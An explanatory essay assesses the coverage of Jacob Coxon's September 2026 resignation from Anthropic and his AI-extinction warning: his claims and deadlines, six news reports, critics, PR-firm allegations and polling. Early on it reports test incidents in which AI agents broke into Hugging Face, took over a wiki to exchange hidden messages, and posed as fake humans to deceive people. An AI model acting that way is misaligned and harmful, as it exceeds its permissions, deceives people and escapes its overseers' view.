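In September 2026 a little-known researcher quit Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and within a week senators, company heads and television presenters were arguing about it. Many reports repeated his warning and its deadline but gave readers no independent way to judge either. Some of his critics focused on who was helping him, which matters for judging his honesty but hardly for judging whether AI is dangerous.

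### The first week

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and also took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents created fake human identities to deceive people (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*).

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned on September 8. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. The Wall Street Journal had an exclusive interview with him, and by late September his posts had more than 170 million views.

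Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), backed him up within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* also quotes the rest of his reply, in which he said that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one.

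The next evening Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". On September 12 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. Nate Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress that week, but about six came and asked questions such as how much time was left. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China accused the American executives of fearmongering.

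None of the warnings was new. Hubinger had said much the same in a 2022 talk that attracted little attention, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Greek by Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;* He worked for an obscure nonprofit then, but by 2026 he led a team at a company preparing to sell shares at a valuation of over $1 trillion. His new position and the summer's break-ins probably explain the attention better than any new argument for extinction. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, similarly attributes the attention Coxon received to the Hugging Face attack, which had already kept AI in the news for weeks.

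### Four claims in one message

Coxon's thread made at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

He claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. The best test would be an anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies. Reporters mostly cited Hubinger's post, which is good evidence of what one senior employee believes and weaker evidence of what the colleagues he included in "we" believe. They could have added that three quarters of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the chance of a disaster at 1% or more, so the belief that AI "could" do this is common.

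But Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a general fear among the people building AI. He said that executives express more fear in private than in public, but readers have only his word for that unless other current or former employees confirm it.

His deadline, the end of the decade, had less support. Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036, so it doesn't confirm a claim about 2030. If Hubinger had put the risk at exactly 10% and spread it evenly over those ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. It would be lower if most of the risk came in the later years, when AI systems should be more capable.

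Coxon also gave different events and dates in different interviews. The quotations come from International Business Times and from Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*, which reports his BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg.

| Where he said it | What could happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| X | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Wall Street Journal | Things are "out of control" | By the end of 2027 |
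| WIRED | A catastrophe, if alignment fails | In the next few years |
| CNN | Extinction caused by current models | No risk "right now" |
| BBC | A "strong chance" that everyone dies, unless progress slows | "In the immediate future" |
| BBC | A swarm of bots takes over the internet | Realistic in six months to a year |

These statements are compatible, since people could lose control of AI years before it killed anyone. But "a strong chance" in "the immediate future" is a much bigger claim than "could" by the end of the decade, so people who watched only the BBC interview would have heard a different forecast from the one in the thread.

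To support any of these dates, Coxon would have to show that a sufficiently capable system could exist by then and that people would fail to control it. The median LEAP forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance by 2030 can't be higher. If extinction would require a system at least as capable as LEAP's definition of AGI, extinction by 2030 can't be more likely than that either. Many informed people expect AGI sooner, so the forecast doesn't refute Coxon, but reporters could have shown readers that the deadline is disputed by mentioning both views.

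The claim that the companies act irresponsibly is the easiest to investigate, because it concerns things they have already done. Coxon supplied little evidence of his own. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Both his supporters and his critics call him a "whistleblower", but he rejects the word because he revealed no company secrets.

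Critics of the alarm offered better evidence. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for months without disclosing it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Both are specific failures that a regulator could investigate. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence also supports the charge of gambling, at least for readers who think superintelligence may be near. Anthropic replied to the BBC that it builds some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and publishes its test results.

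Finally, Coxon claimed that none of this was marketing. His finances are fairly consistent with that claim. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees there don't own any shares until they have stayed for six. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest, but calling for a temporary ban on improving AI models seems unlikely to raise their price.

Companies can still benefit from a sincere warning. The blogger Zvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, which they wouldn't do if they wanted to use it as advertising. Such discouragement would be strong evidence against the advertising explanation if reporters could document it, for example with internal messages or employment contracts. But Hubinger posted his estimate under his own name while working at Anthropic, so any discouragement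 there can't be very strict.

### What six reports told their readers

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of the September coverage. The table describes how six reports treated Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. These are examples rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how common any omission was. An independent expert here means someone who neither works for a large AI company nor campaigns on the risk.

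| Report | Independent expert | Survey evidence | Time frame | Motives examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* | No | No | End of the decade | No, only Coxon's denial |
| Mint, relaying Axios | No | No | End of the decade | Yes, his unvested shares |
| Business Today, relaying the BBC | No, but two company heads disagree | No | Several, from six months to a decade | No |
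| Reporter.gr, relaying the Washington Post | Yes, two | No | Within the next decade | Partly, through the history of the safety movement |
| Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, from the Wall Street Journal | No | No | End of the decade | Yes, at length |
| Asianet Newsable, relaying Pirate Wires | No | No | End of the decade | Yes, his publicity |

All six gave a time frame, and none gave survey evidence. One sentence could have told readers that the median estimate in the 2024 survey of AI researchers was 10%, with no deadline. They could then have seen that Hubinger's number is not unusual among researchers, although his deadline is.

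The experts in the Washington Post report were the most useful to readers because they gave reasons both to take Coxon seriously and to doubt him. Nathan Lambert, formerly a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that he had once dismissed Amodei's prediction that AI would take over software engineers' work, and that AI now writes all his code. He therefore credits the safety movement with foresight about technology, but he added that being right about recent trends doesn't make people right about more speculative predictions. Sara Hooker, who runs an AI start-up, said that the same predictions had circulated for years and were now reaching a public already anxious about AI.

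Three of the reports each relay a single interview or investigation, so they could hardly contain more than the original reporter found out. Relaying can also lose context. A reader who sees only the ">10%" will not learn that Hubinger thinks current models are harmless in this respect, or that "within the next decade" is later than Coxon's date.

### Complaints about the coverage

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but thinks reporters had no idea how to question them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might drive humans extinct, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had anything more. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his 10% figure.

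Both questions were worth asking, but Ball is less convincing when he says that a number plucked from the air "is not how probabilities work". People can sensibly estimate a probability without a formula, and superforecasters do it all the time. Readers need to know the reasoning behind the estimate. An interviewer could have asked Hubinger what discoveries would make him halve or double his.

The magazine Prospect also criticized reporters for asking so little about where the claims came from. When Hinton endorsed the estimate on Newsnight, the presenter Victoria Derbyshire answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that journalists are that credulous with anyone from the industry, while they ignore critics or pigeonhole them as skeptics. The sources in the table fit her complaint, since most of the people quoted work or used to work for AI companies.

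Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, made a related objection more rudely, saying that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy" about climate change. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, and a former colleague told the Wall Street Journal that other people then train the model how to behave. So Coxon is well placed to describe how fast AI is improving and what his colleagues say at work, but he has no special authority on whether a superintelligence would kill people. Delangue's objection applies much less to Hubinger, whose job is to study how such systems could go wrong.

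Ball and Moody both object to reports that the agents had "gone rogue". The phrase makes an engineering failure sound like a decision by the machine, which shifts attention away from the company that ran the test. Ball adds that OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been watching. He concedes a good deal to his opponents with that condition, because one of their fears is that nobody will be watching when a more capable system escapes.

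The older complaint about distraction also returned. In The Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. The experiments on readers found little sign of such a distraction, but September's newspaper coverage would be a good place to look for one.

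Bode says that Coxon offered "zero evidence", and that the New York Times nonetheless presented him to listeners as a brave rebel whose act would change everything. The charge of "zero evidence" is roughly right about extinction by 2030 but wrong about what AI researchers believe. Bode also thinks reporters should have asked Coxon how he voted, because Coxon praised Trump on Fox News as a dealmaker and agreed with him that predictions of climate doom were overplayed. Coxon's view of the climate gives readers some reason to question his judgment of evidence, but they would learn nothing about AI from how he voted.

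Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, but reporters can say which parts of the question have answers, such as what researchers believe and what went wrong in the tests.

Other writers thought the press was finally catching up. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argues that after the summer's reports, the two things left to do are to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. The incidents make a strong case for rules about how companies test and contain their agents. Fearing extinction requires further argument, because a system that can break into a website may be a long way from one that can defeat every attempt to stop it. Coxon himself told CNN that today's models aren't intelligent enough to do that.

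### Who helped Coxon

Conservative commentators suspected an organized campaign almost immediately. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out that three well-known advocates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted Coxon's announcement within 15 minutes. It also reported that in 2022 Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for AI regulation and has invested in Anthropic. One commentator used a photograph from a July conference to argue that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, not four. Townhall conceded that none of this disproves what Coxon said.

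The early reposts are weak evidence of a plot, because people who work full time on AI risk would have shared such a post quickly anyway. Coxon's length of service also matters little, because he described both companies and had been at OpenAI since 2023.

The critics disagreed about whom the supposed campaign served. One critic quoted in Townhall thought it was meant to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". In France, Epelboin (2026), in *L’Humanité détruite par l’IA ?*, suggested it would protect American companies' closed models from freely available Chinese ones. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, saw billionaires trying to profit from panic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued instead that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on Coxon, though he granted that many well-funded groups also spread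 the message about AI risk.

On September 24 the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm, had been working with Coxon as his warning spread. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Pirate Wires based its report on a September 9 email in which the firm tried to book an interview for him, and on two people who said they had direct knowledge of the arrangement. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the institute that Soares runs.

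SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, is a web forum post that copies Pirate Wires' own announcement. The announcement adds that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's resignation. If that is true, the firm knew about the resignation beforehand. But this detail comes from one unnamed source, and the email shows only what the firm was doing a day after the resignation.

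Judging by its clients, the firm doesn't work for a single cause. According to Asianet Newsable, its clients have included Timnit Gebru, a critic of the movement Yudkowsky belongs to. RedState also lists large foundations such as Ford and Gates.

Coxon had already given slightly different answers about outside help. On September 9 Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with "any third parties" on his whistleblowing, and he said, "Not at all." He told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organization to promote the announcement before he posted it, and that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Neither he nor the firm responded to Pirate Wires' request for comment.

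If Pirate Wires is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was false or at least badly misleading, while his answer to the Washington Post could still be true. Before the Pirate Wires report, Ann Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noticed that the second answer covers only organizations and only the time before the post. Even without the email, "not at all" is hard to reconcile with a group chat of ten people and advice from campaigners. Perhaps Coxon thought Baier was asking about paid help or about who was behind his decision. He could clear up much of this by saying when he first spoke to the firm and who paid it.

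Coxon also told people who called him a plant that he was real and so were his beliefs. One of Althouse's readers fairly objected that people in a coordinated campaign can believe every word they say. Obsolete gives a better reply, arguing that no fake campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. That is a good reason to think the public's interest was real, but it doesn't show that nobody helped to start it.

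Whether somebody had a publicist is almost no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone, because people hire publicists for true messages as well as false ones. If 60% of people with a correct warning and 60% of people with a mistaken one get professional help to spread it, learning that Coxon had help should not change a reader's opinion. It would count against him only if people with mistaken warnings were more likely to get such help, and none of his critics has shown that.

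If Coxon misled Baier about his publicity, readers have some reason to be more careful with his account of what executives say in private, because that account rests on his word. They have no new reason to doubt Hubinger's estimate, the incident reports or the surveys of researchers, none of which depends on him. Asianet Newsable told its readers that the Pirate Wires report doesn't challenge his claims about the risk. RedState put "whistleblower" in quotation marks in its headline, which encourages readers to treat doubts about his honesty as doubts about the risk.

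### Polls after the resignation

The analyst David Shor reported, in figures that Zvi quotes, that voters' concern about AI grew as much in one September week as in the whole previous year. This is the only new result that compares the same measure before and after the resignation. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime, and if concern grew little over the previous year, the week's increase was also small. Amodei published his essay that same week, and the launch of GPT-6 Astra was still in the news, so the whole increase can't be attributed to Coxon's resignation.

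Shor also found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". In October 2025, 53% of respondents told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The two questions are too different for the 11-point gap to show that fear has risen. Many people who doubt that AI will destroy humanity would agree that it could pose a threat, so the newer figure might well be higher even if nobody had changed their mind.

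Another poll, which the betting site Polymarket publicized, found that nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development. Slowing and stopping are very different policies, so the combined figure doesn't show how many people want what Coxon wants. Shor reports that large majorities in both parties backed immediate government action on AI even after hearing about the risk of falling behind China, which suggests that support for some action is fairly firm.

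Zvi, who welcomes the change in opinion, doubts that all of it will last once voters have to weigh AI against other issues. Shor could test this by repeating the questions during a month when AI gets little news coverage.
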